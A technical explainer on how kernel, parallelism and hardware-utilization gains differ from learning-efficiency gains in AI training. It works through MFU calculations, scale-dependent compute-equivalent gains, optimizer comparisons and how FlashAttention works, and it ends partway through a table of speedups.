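# Kernel, parallelism and hardware-utilization gains in AI training, and whether they depend on scale

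## Operations per second and operations needed

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large matrices on specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Manufacturers quote a peak speed, but real training runs fall well short of it because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

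A developer can get more out of a fixed stock of chips through throughput gains or learning-efficiency gains. A throughput gain means the same chips finish more useful work per second. Engineers can achieve this by writing better kernels (programs that each run one operation on a chip), reducing waiting when a run is spread over thousands of chips, or computing with less precise numbers. Researchers can also change the model, the data or the training method so that the model reaches a given performance after fewer operations, which is a learning-efficiency gain.

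Growth models of AI research, which forecasters use to estimate how fast progress would be if AI systems did the research themselves, usually combine all of this into one software multiplier. They apply it equally to a small experiment and to the largest training run. That assumption now looks doubtful for learning efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) attributes most of the historical gain to changes that help more at larger compute scales, though it does not cover throughput.

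### The accounting identity

The number of operations in a training run follows from the hardware:

FLOP performed = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use this identity to estimate the compute behind published models, and suggest assuming 30% utilization for large language models when the developer doesn't report a figure. *Estimation*, a set of method notes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applies it to the 2020 image model ImageGPT. The developer reported about 2,500 days of V100 GPU time. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

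The same quantity can come from the model instead of the machines. In a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one number and adds the product to a sum, which is 2 FLOP for every token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, hence the common estimate:

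training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models route each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, Epoch AI counts only the experts that run.

Dividing the model's count by the machines' capacity gives model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy* states it per second of training, and *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) is explicit that the peak must be the one for the number format in use, since chips run faster on shorter numbers:

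MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

Learning efficiency enters as one more factor. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute times the efficiency gain of the software, measured against some older method. Written out in full:

effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × time × learning-efficiency factor

A throughput gain raises utilization (or, with shorter numbers, the usable peak). A learning-efficiency gain raises the last factor.

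### A worked example

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough figures to do the full calculation. Beam is a mixture-of-experts language model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days. Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 of those days, leaving 20.2. The run's "goodput", the share of time spent on training steps that survived into the final model, was 77%; the rest went to failures, restarts and lost work.

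| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 6 × 23.4 billion | 1.40 × 10¹¹ |
| FLOP for the whole run | 1.40 × 10¹¹ × 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.34 × 10²⁴ |
| Peak rate of the cluster | 6,144 × 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Productive time | 20.2 days × 77% | 15.6 days, or 1.34 million seconds |
| Capacity in that time | 1.38 × 10¹⁹ × 1.34 million | 1.86 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
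| MFU | 3.34 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.86 × 10²⁵ | 18% |

The result agrees with the average MFU that Reflection AI reports. (The definition of goodput could also mean that the 77% applies to all 21.9 days, in which case the result would be just under 17%.) MFU was 21% in steady running. The average is lower because speed recovered slowly after each of 103 restarts. The median time to return to 90% of normal MFU was 34 minutes.

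Over the 20.2 days, including unproductive hours, the cluster delivered about 14% of its peak, which is 18% utilization during productive hours times 77% goodput. The "utilization" in the identity therefore depends on whether unproductive hours are counted, and there is more than one way to raise it. Before the last fifth of the steps, engineers relaunched the run with infrastructure fixes. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so reliability work alone increased retained training time per day by 26%.

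An MFU near 20% is low compared with published figures but not unusual in practice. Epoch AI puts large distributed runs at 30–50%, but *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks across a collection of Nvidia's own clusters.

### Useful operations and executed operations

MFU counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, but chips often execute more. A forward pass produces intermediate values, called activations, which the backward pass needs again. In a large model, activations can exceed the chips' memory, so the software discards them and computes them a second time. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) therefore reports both model FLOPs utilization and hardware FLOPs utilization, which also counts the repeated work.

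The distinction matters when judging whether a run got faster. In that paper's tests on a model of GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters, 64 A100 GPUs), a training step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation and 13.75 seconds with techniques that save memory and recompute only the parts that need little arithmetic. The faster version had an MFU of 51.4% and a hardware utilization of 52.8%. The step times imply an MFU of about 39% for the slower version, but full recomputation adds an extra forward pass, or a third more operations, so its hardware utilization was about 52%. The two versions therefore had nearly the same hardware utilization, although one trained the model 32% faster.

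Counters on the chip have the same property, since they register everything the chip executes. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's matrix units are busy by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. The product includes recomputed work and operations on the zeros that kernels add to pad matrices of awkward sizes, but calculating it doesn't require a formula for the model. One 288-GPU job had reported an MFU of 54%, among the best in the fleet, while the counters showed 26%, because the training software had the wrong FLOP count for an unusual architecture. The "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools is even less informative. It can stay high while MFU drops if the work is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units wait for data to be moved.

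MFU is also a poor way to compare training across chip generations. A steady 21% on Beam's GPUs is about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip. The best result in the 2022 tests was 56.3% on A100s, which have a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so each chip did about 176 trillion. The newer chips do more than twice the useful work per second at well under half the MFU. Measuring a throughput gain properly means comparing the same computation on the same chips before and after a change.

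### The compute-equivalent gain as a function

Learning efficiency has to be measured differently, because the methods being compared do not perform the same computation. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for a given performance. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C), defined so that the new training method A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method A with compute C.

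A claim that a method is "3× more efficient" gives the value of f at one point. If f is constant, the gain is scale-invariant, and a test at any size gives the factor for every size. Otherwise, the gain is scale-dependent. (Other authors call these compute-independent and compute-dependent.) Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a 2× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which might still be 2× at 10²⁵ FLOP or might have grown to 1,000×. The table adds a midpoint, which assumes that the growing gain follows a power law.

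| Compute with the old method | Constant f | New method needs | Growing f | New method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2× | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2× | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2× | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 45× | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000× | 10²² |

At the smallest size the two methods are indistinguishable.

Whether f grows comes down to slopes. A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, tends to fall with compute as a power law, L = E + aC^(−α), where E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. Suppose the old method has constants a and α, the new one has a′ and α′, and E is the same for both. Setting the losses equal and solving for f gives

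f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and f is constant, so on logarithmic axes the new curve is the old one shifted horizontally. If the new method has the steeper curve, f rises with C without limit. The difference in slope need not be large. In the table's growing column, α is 27% smaller than α′.

Developers run this test routinely. Reflection AI tried each proposed change to Beam's training recipe on a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It fitted a curve to the baseline and used it to estimate how many FLOP the baseline would have needed to match the changed model's loss. It treated differences under 5% as noise and accepted a change only if the gain held reliably across the series.

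### Three things called scale

The C in f(C) is training FLOP. Throughput is usually plotted against some other quantity, which the literature also calls "scale".

Training FLOP alone should hardly affect operations per second. Training the same model on the same chips for twice as many steps repeats the same computation twice as many times, at the same utilization.

A model's width (the size of the matrices in each layer) and context length (how many tokens it processes together) determine how its work divides among kinds of operation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a fuller count of FLOP per token, 6N + 12LHQT, for N parameters, L layers, H attention heads of size Q, and a context of T tokens. The added term is for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. With GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, a width H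 × Q of 12,288) and a context of 2,048 tokens, this term adds less than 3%. With 131,072 tokens, it would be about 1.8 times the 6N term. A kernel that speeds up only attention could therefore speed up training by very different factors on two models with the same number of parameters.

Context length can also distort the measurement. Beam's MFU was 13.7% in a later training stage with a 32,000-token context and 7.7% with 512,000 tokens. Some of that fall may be because Reflection AI leaves attention out of its FLOP count. This omits about 2% of the FLOPs in the main run, but presumably a larger share at long context.

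Utilization also depends on the number of chips, because more chips means more communication. The size of the loss depends on what else the developer holds fixed. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), doubling the cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs with the same amount of data per training step lowered throughput per GPU by 8%, from 1,156 to 1,060 trillion FLOP/s. When the data per step grew in proportion to the cluster, tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096 to 12,288 lowered throughput per GPU by less than 2%.

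Real training runs tend to increase all three together, as do many published comparisons. In the 2022 recomputation tests, MFU rose from 41.5% for a 22-billion-parameter model to 56.3% for a trillion-parameter one. But the number of GPUs also rose from 8 to 512, and the layer width from 6,144 to 25,600, so the result does not prove that utilization improves with scale. The wider layers probably more than made up for the extra communication, though the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also does not show whether the same trillion-parameter model would run as well on ten times as many chips.

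### Why a faster kernel scores 1×

The CEG is a ratio of FLOP counts. A faster kernel performs the same training computation in less time, so the FLOP count doesn't change and the CEG is 1 regardless of the speedup. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel. In an experiment with a model of about 110 million parameters, FlashAttention cut the time for 50,000 training steps from 484 to 320 minutes, a 1.5× speedup, but the measured CEG was 1.000. The paper records the gain as 1× and notes the speedup beside it.

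Researchers chose to count FLOP knowing this. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) wanted to measure algorithmic improvement separately from changes in hardware and prices. They report that the FLOP needed to reach the same image-recognition accuracy had fallen 10×, while the dollar cost in a public contest had fallen 184×, from $2,323 to $12.60. They list higher utilization, better chips and cheaper cloud computing among the causes of the larger drop, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on training language models, uses FLOP because the count does not depend on hardware or low-level optimization, but acknowledges that this can be a drawback when a model is designed partly for hardware speed.

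For a developer paying for chips by the hour, the omission is large. Rearranged, the identity reads

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

For any single run, halving the FLOP needed and doubling the utilization have the same effect on time and cost. If the developer keeps the time fixed instead, doubling the utilization allows twice as many FLOP. Because the two gains are interchangeable in this way, it is natural for a growth model to merge them. *GATE* (2025), one such model, represents software efficiency as the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP. A throughput gain belongs in that number only if "physical FLOP" means the operations the chips could deliver at some reference utilization. If it means the operations they actually performed, the gain is already counted in the physical compute.

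The two need not behave alike across runs of different sizes. Let g be the time a computation takes before a throughput improvement divided by the time it takes afterwards, on the same chips. A single software multiplier is correct for throughput if g is the same in a small experiment as in a frontier run, even though the two runs differ in training FLOP, model shape and number of chips. Sanderson and colleagues also timed a model of about 50 million parameters, and the same kernel cut its training time from 106 minutes to 83. That gives a g of 1.28, compared with 1.51 for the model twice the size.

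## How gains in learning efficiency change with scale

The best-known estimate of progress in learning efficiency is a single multiplier that grows with time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They estimated that improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Their data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted three standard collections of text.

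They started from a scaling law that splits a model's loss into an irreducible part E, a part due to its limited number of parameters N, and a part due to its limited number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute equals physical compute times a single exponential function of the publication date. The fitted multiplier doubled about every eight months.

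A multiplier that depends only on the date assigns the same efficiency gain to a tiny model from 2023 as to the largest. Ho and colleagues doubted that this was right. They had not seen a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data, and they expected some innovations to help more at large scale and others to help less. They also fitted versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these explained the data about as well. Models had grown larger as methods improved, so the two effects were hard to separate using historical data. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI warned against using the estimate to predict the performance of models with small compute budgets.

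### Old and new methods at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues instead reimplemented old training methods and compared them with new ones. (The figures here are from the latest version of their paper; Epoch AI and Forethought commented on the first, whose numbers differ somewhat.) The most important comparison is between the Transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, and the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. The comparison measures compute in FLOP, so it excludes the Transformer's separate advantage of running faster on parallel hardware.

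The first experiments were ablations, in which the team reversed one improvement at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but comparing the modern Transformer directly with the LSTM gave only 7.9×. The team suggests that components work best with others of their own generation. If so, swapping out one component at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

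The team took estimates from the literature for innovations that were too hard to test at this size: about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Even with these included, the total gain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP is 76×, about 1/290 of the 22,000× estimate.

### How a steeper curve makes a gain grow

To find out whether scale explains the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest:

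LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Let m be the number of times more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer that uses compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

39.7 × (mC)^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

m = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.33

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.1.

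| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5× |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400× |

The last row uses the paper's figure for the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023. The LSTM runs reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row after the first is an extrapolation. With a modern Transformer in place of the 2017-style one, the paper reports a gain of 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. It estimates the gain to be about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

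The size of the gain also depends on which method's budget is fixed. The table fixes the Transformer's budget, while the function f(C) fixes the old method's. With the same two curves, a Transformer needs only about 230 times less compute to match an LSTM given 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The 1,400× figure is larger because the LSTM has to match a much better model. The paper's historical totals correspond to the larger figure, which makes sense because developers spent those budgets on Transformers.

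### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A gain can also grow with scale when it comes from correcting a rule whose error grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Under this rule, a training run with 100 times as much compute should use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, both should increase roughly tenfold. Later work traced the error in the first rule partly to the small size of the models used to derive it.

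Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule for allocating compute to Chinchilla's, assuming that the Chinchilla loss formula is correct. By their formula, the gain is about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost none at 10¹⁹, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. The two rules agree near the scales that Kaplan's team studied and diverge at smaller and larger scales.

The size of this gain is uncertain. Ho and colleagues compared the lowest loss that each formula predicts and found a gain of 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The newer expression gives about 26× at PaLM's compute (about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The gain grows with scale in both calculations, but neither establishes how much developers actually lost, because it is unclear how many of them followed Kaplan's rule.

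### Where the 3,360× comes from

For 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360×. It has three factors:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes treated as scale-invariant | 2.6× | 12% |

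The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 separates 3,360× from 22,000×, and the paper suggests that this gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents.

If this reconstruction is roughly right, much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas came from developers applying more compute to a few old ones. Using the first version's numbers, Forethought estimated a gain of 155× from 2017 to 2025 with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400× when compute grew as it actually did. The latest fits give a similar fixed-compute gain of about 160×, which is a Transformer advantage of about 62× at 10¹⁸ FLOP multiplied by 2.6 for the constant gains. Most of this still comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which happened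 only once.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen as the baseline. For example, a developer might train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× efficiency gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, the developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all measured against dense Transformers. Both figures are correct, so a growth rate for learning efficiency means little without a named baseline and a specified path of compute growth.

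### How far to trust the extrapolation

The obvious weakness is that the conclusion concerns scales far beyond those tested. Epoch AI objected that the first version extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. In the latest version's sensitivity test, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total gain from 3,360× to between 485× and 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their dominance is much better supported than the 3,360× estimate.

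Poor tuning could bias the slopes too. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly as scale increases. Tuning has changed a similar comparison between optimizers, the rules that turn error signals into changes to the parameters. SGD, a simple optimizer, long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work on speech that also found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs.

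The team also ran no experiments on data, which might be an even larger omission. Epoch AI argues that better data, including text written by other models, may account for the bulk of recent progress. Its example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved during a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent methods. But Gundlach and colleagues note that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a 10× gain has been claimed for one newer dataset. Data gains also don't always grow with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor data helped at small compute budgets but became counterproductive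 with enough compute.

These measurements exclude post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of a roughly 10× increase in compute on some benchmarks. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. It acknowledges there is no conclusive evidence for this. The 88% is therefore a share of only the pretraining gains that one team reconstructed, and the share for AI progress as a whole is unknown.

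### Does the gain from mixture-of-experts grow?

The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant is the 2× for mixture-of-experts, which they take from other people's papers. One found slightly less than 2×, and another found a larger gain but did not compare models at equal compute.

Forethought argues that the true gain is larger and rises with compute. It cites two scaling studies, one estimating a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The two estimates cannot lie on the same rising curve, because the larger gain is at the smaller budget. But both studies find that the gain rises with compute, and because they were designed to measure how it scales, they are better evidence on this question than a comparison at one size. In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues concede that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may make the gain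 depend on scale, but they leave these methods out because they fall outside the period the paper covers.

Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total gain at 2023 compute levels from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. It would also close most of the remaining gap with the 22,000× estimate. The gain seems more likely to grow with scale than to stay constant, though the exponent is unsettled.

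### Optimizers, whose gains may shrink

Learning-efficiency gains can also fade as models grow. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat each layer's matrix of parameters as a whole, and their developers have claimed that they need as little as half the compute AdamW does.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one carefully and calculated how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. They found that many claimed gains came from weak baselines. Adjusting one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers gained up to 1.4× on the smallest models but only about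 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

At a fixed model size, the gain from these optimizers grew with the number of tokens. Extra training compute can therefore raise or lower the gain, depending on whether it is used for more data or a larger model, so the gain can't be described as a function of total compute alone.

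The decline with model size may be another tuning problem. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the size of each update and the strength of weight decay (which keeps parameters from growing too large) as models became wider. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer then kept a gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the gain quickly disappeared. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in estimated compute.

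In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a follow-up to the 2025 benchmark, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also found that the decline was avoidable. They replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's gain over AdamW from about 10% to 20–30%. Muon with this rule also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

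Other results from 2026 still conflict on whether Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* reports nearly identical exponents for AdamW and Muon, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Muon's advantage shrinks with scale, while the advantage of another optimizer, ADANA, grows to about 1.4×. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* also reports that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Weak baselines also remain a problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that comparisons without proper tuning overstated the gain from one modification of Muon about tenfold, although the small remaining gain grew with model size.

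Large training runs suggest that the advantage does not disappear. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, while processing twice as much data per step. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, uses a version of Muon for its V4 model, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). Most of this evidence fits a roughly constant gain of 1.1× to 1.5×, if developers retune as they scale.

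### The gains that stay constant

The best-supported scale-invariant gains are refinements to the Transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues measured them one at a time on their small model:

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| Normalizing values before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
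| Simpler normalization (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedule for the size of updates | under 1.05× |

Together, these changes should give about 3.55× if their gains multiplied, but the measured total was 1.33×. The Transformer with all of them had an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 without them. The authors treat this difference as negligible, but taken literally, it would roughly double the gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, from 1.33× to about 2.7×.

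Replacing SGD with Adam gave another 1.67×, also with little difference in slope. Published estimates put the gain from better tokenizers at up to 1.68×, though nobody has shown that this gain is constant. Multiplying these by 1.33×, a generous 1.4× for newer optimizers and 2× for mixture-of-experts gives about 10×, but the ablations suggest that such products are too high. If the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, as seems likely, the constant part, excluding data, is at most about 5×.

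## Fused kernels and the share of work they speed up

A kernel speeds up one kind of operation and leaves the rest of the training step unchanged. How much it speeds up a whole run depends on how much faster that operation becomes, which is determined mostly by the chip, and on what share of the run's time the operation took before, which is determined mostly by the model's shape. FlashAttention is the best-documented example of both.

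### Fast memory, slow memory and the roofline

A GPU has one large, slow memory and many small, fast ones. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the main memory of Nvidia's A100, called high-bandwidth memory, holds 40 to 80 GB and moves 1.5 to 2.0 trillion bytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors has its own 192 KB of on-chip memory. Together these small memories hold only about 21 MB but move roughly 19 trillion bytes per second.

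A kernel copies its inputs from main memory onto the chip, computes, and writes the results back. Whether the copying or the computing takes longer depends on the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved to or from main memory. The roofline model turns this into a speed limit:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

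The limit rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. For an A100 with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 2.0 trillion bytes per second, the limit reaches that peak at 156 FLOP per byte. Operations below that intensity are memory-bound, and operations above it are compute-bound.

Adding a constant to every number in a 16-bit matrix is an extreme case, because the chip reads two bytes and writes two bytes for each addition, an intensity of 0.25 FLOP per byte. This limits the chip to 0.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.16% of its peak. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves three matrices of 2n² bytes each, so the intensity is n/3. It reaches the threshold at a width of about 470. A layer 768 wide has an intensity of 256 FLOP per byte, only modestly above the threshold, while a layer 12,288 wide has an intensity of 4,096.

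Fusion raises the arithmetic intensity of memory-bound work. Three successive simple operations on a matrix normally take three reads and three writes. A fused kernel reads the matrix once, applies all three operations on the chip and writes the result once, which cuts memory traffic to a third. In training, however, the backward pass needs the intermediate values, so a simple fused kernel still has to write them out. Dao and colleagues also had to work around this problem.

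### How standard attention uses memory

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of h numbers. A context of s tokens gives three matrices, Q, K and V, with s rows and h columns. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head computes

A = QKᵀ

P = softmax(A)

O = PV

A holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of the output O is an average of the values, weighted by the corresponding row of those weights.

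A and P each have s² entries, far more than the inputs. Dao and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium, which has 16 heads per layer with h = 64, on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At two bytes per number, Q takes up 134 MB for one layer, while A takes up 2.1 GB, about 100 times the A100's total on-chip memory. The standard implementation writes A to main memory, reads it back to compute the softmax, writes P, and reads P back for the last multiplication. Masking and dropout (randomly zeroing some entries during training) add more passes over these matrices.

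### FlashAttention step by step

FlashAttention never writes A or P to main memory. It splits Q, K and V into blocks small enough to fit in on-chip memory, a technique called tiling. The kernel loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes their scores, updates the output, and discards the scores.

The difficulty is the softmax, which divides by a total over the whole row when the chip has seen only part of it. Kernels also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers from overflowing, and the largest score may be in a later block. The solution is to keep three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ), and the unnormalized output so far (O). When a block arrives with scores x and values V, the kernel updates them as follows:

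m_new = max(m, largest x in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(x − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + Σ e^(x − m_new) × V

The factor e^(m − m_new) rescales the earlier results to the new maximum. After the last block, O/ℓ is the exact answer. (The 2022 kernel divided by ℓ at every step. Later versions divide once at the end, as here.)

For example, a row of four scores might be split into two blocks. The first has scores 2 and 1 with values 10 and 20, and the second has scores 3 and 0 with values 30 and 40.

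| Step | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 2 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| Rescaled by e⁻¹ to the new maximum | 3 | 0.503 | 6.39 |
| After adding the second block | 3 | 1.553 | 38.38 |

The output is 38.38/1.553 = 24.71, the same as a softmax over all four scores at once.

The backward pass uses P again. FlashAttention stores only the output and the softmax statistics for each row, then recomputes the scores block by block on the chip, so memory use grows in proportion to s instead of s². Recomputing values usually saves memory but takes more time, as in the activation tests described earlier. Here it also saves time, because repeating the arithmetic is faster than fetching s² numbers from main memory.

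In the GPT-2 medium test, FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention but cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The time for a forward and backward pass fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. At the A100's bandwidth, moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so this traffic accounts for between half and two-thirds of the original time.

### Counting memory accesses

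Ignoring constant factors, standard attention makes sh + s² accesses to main memory for each head: sh for the inputs and output, and s² for the score matrices. For FlashAttention, let M be the count of numbers that fit in one processor's on-chip memory. The keys and values have about sh numbers, so they split into sh/M blocks. For each block, the kernel passes once over all the queries and outputs, another sh numbers. Multiplying the two gives

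FlashAttention's accesses ≈ s²h²/M

For long contexts, the saving over standard attention is therefore about M/h². With 100 KB of usable on-chip memory, M is about 50,000, so the saving is about 12× at h = 64 and 3× at h = 128. These estimates are rough because the formula omits constant factors, but the measured reduction was about 9× at h = 64.

Once the context length s is much larger than h, the ratio no longer depends on s, so the kernel saves the same proportion of traffic at 4,000 tokens as at 40,000. The saving does depend on M, the amount of on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can make asymptotically fewer accesses for every value of M, so later kernels had to improve in other ways.

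### The first speedups

Measured alone, the 2022 kernel was up to 3× faster than the attention code in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, at context lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. Whole training runs on eight A100s sped up by 1.15× to 3.5×.

| Model | Context | Compared with | Time before | Time with FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 512 | Nvidia's record-setting code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15× |
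| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7× |
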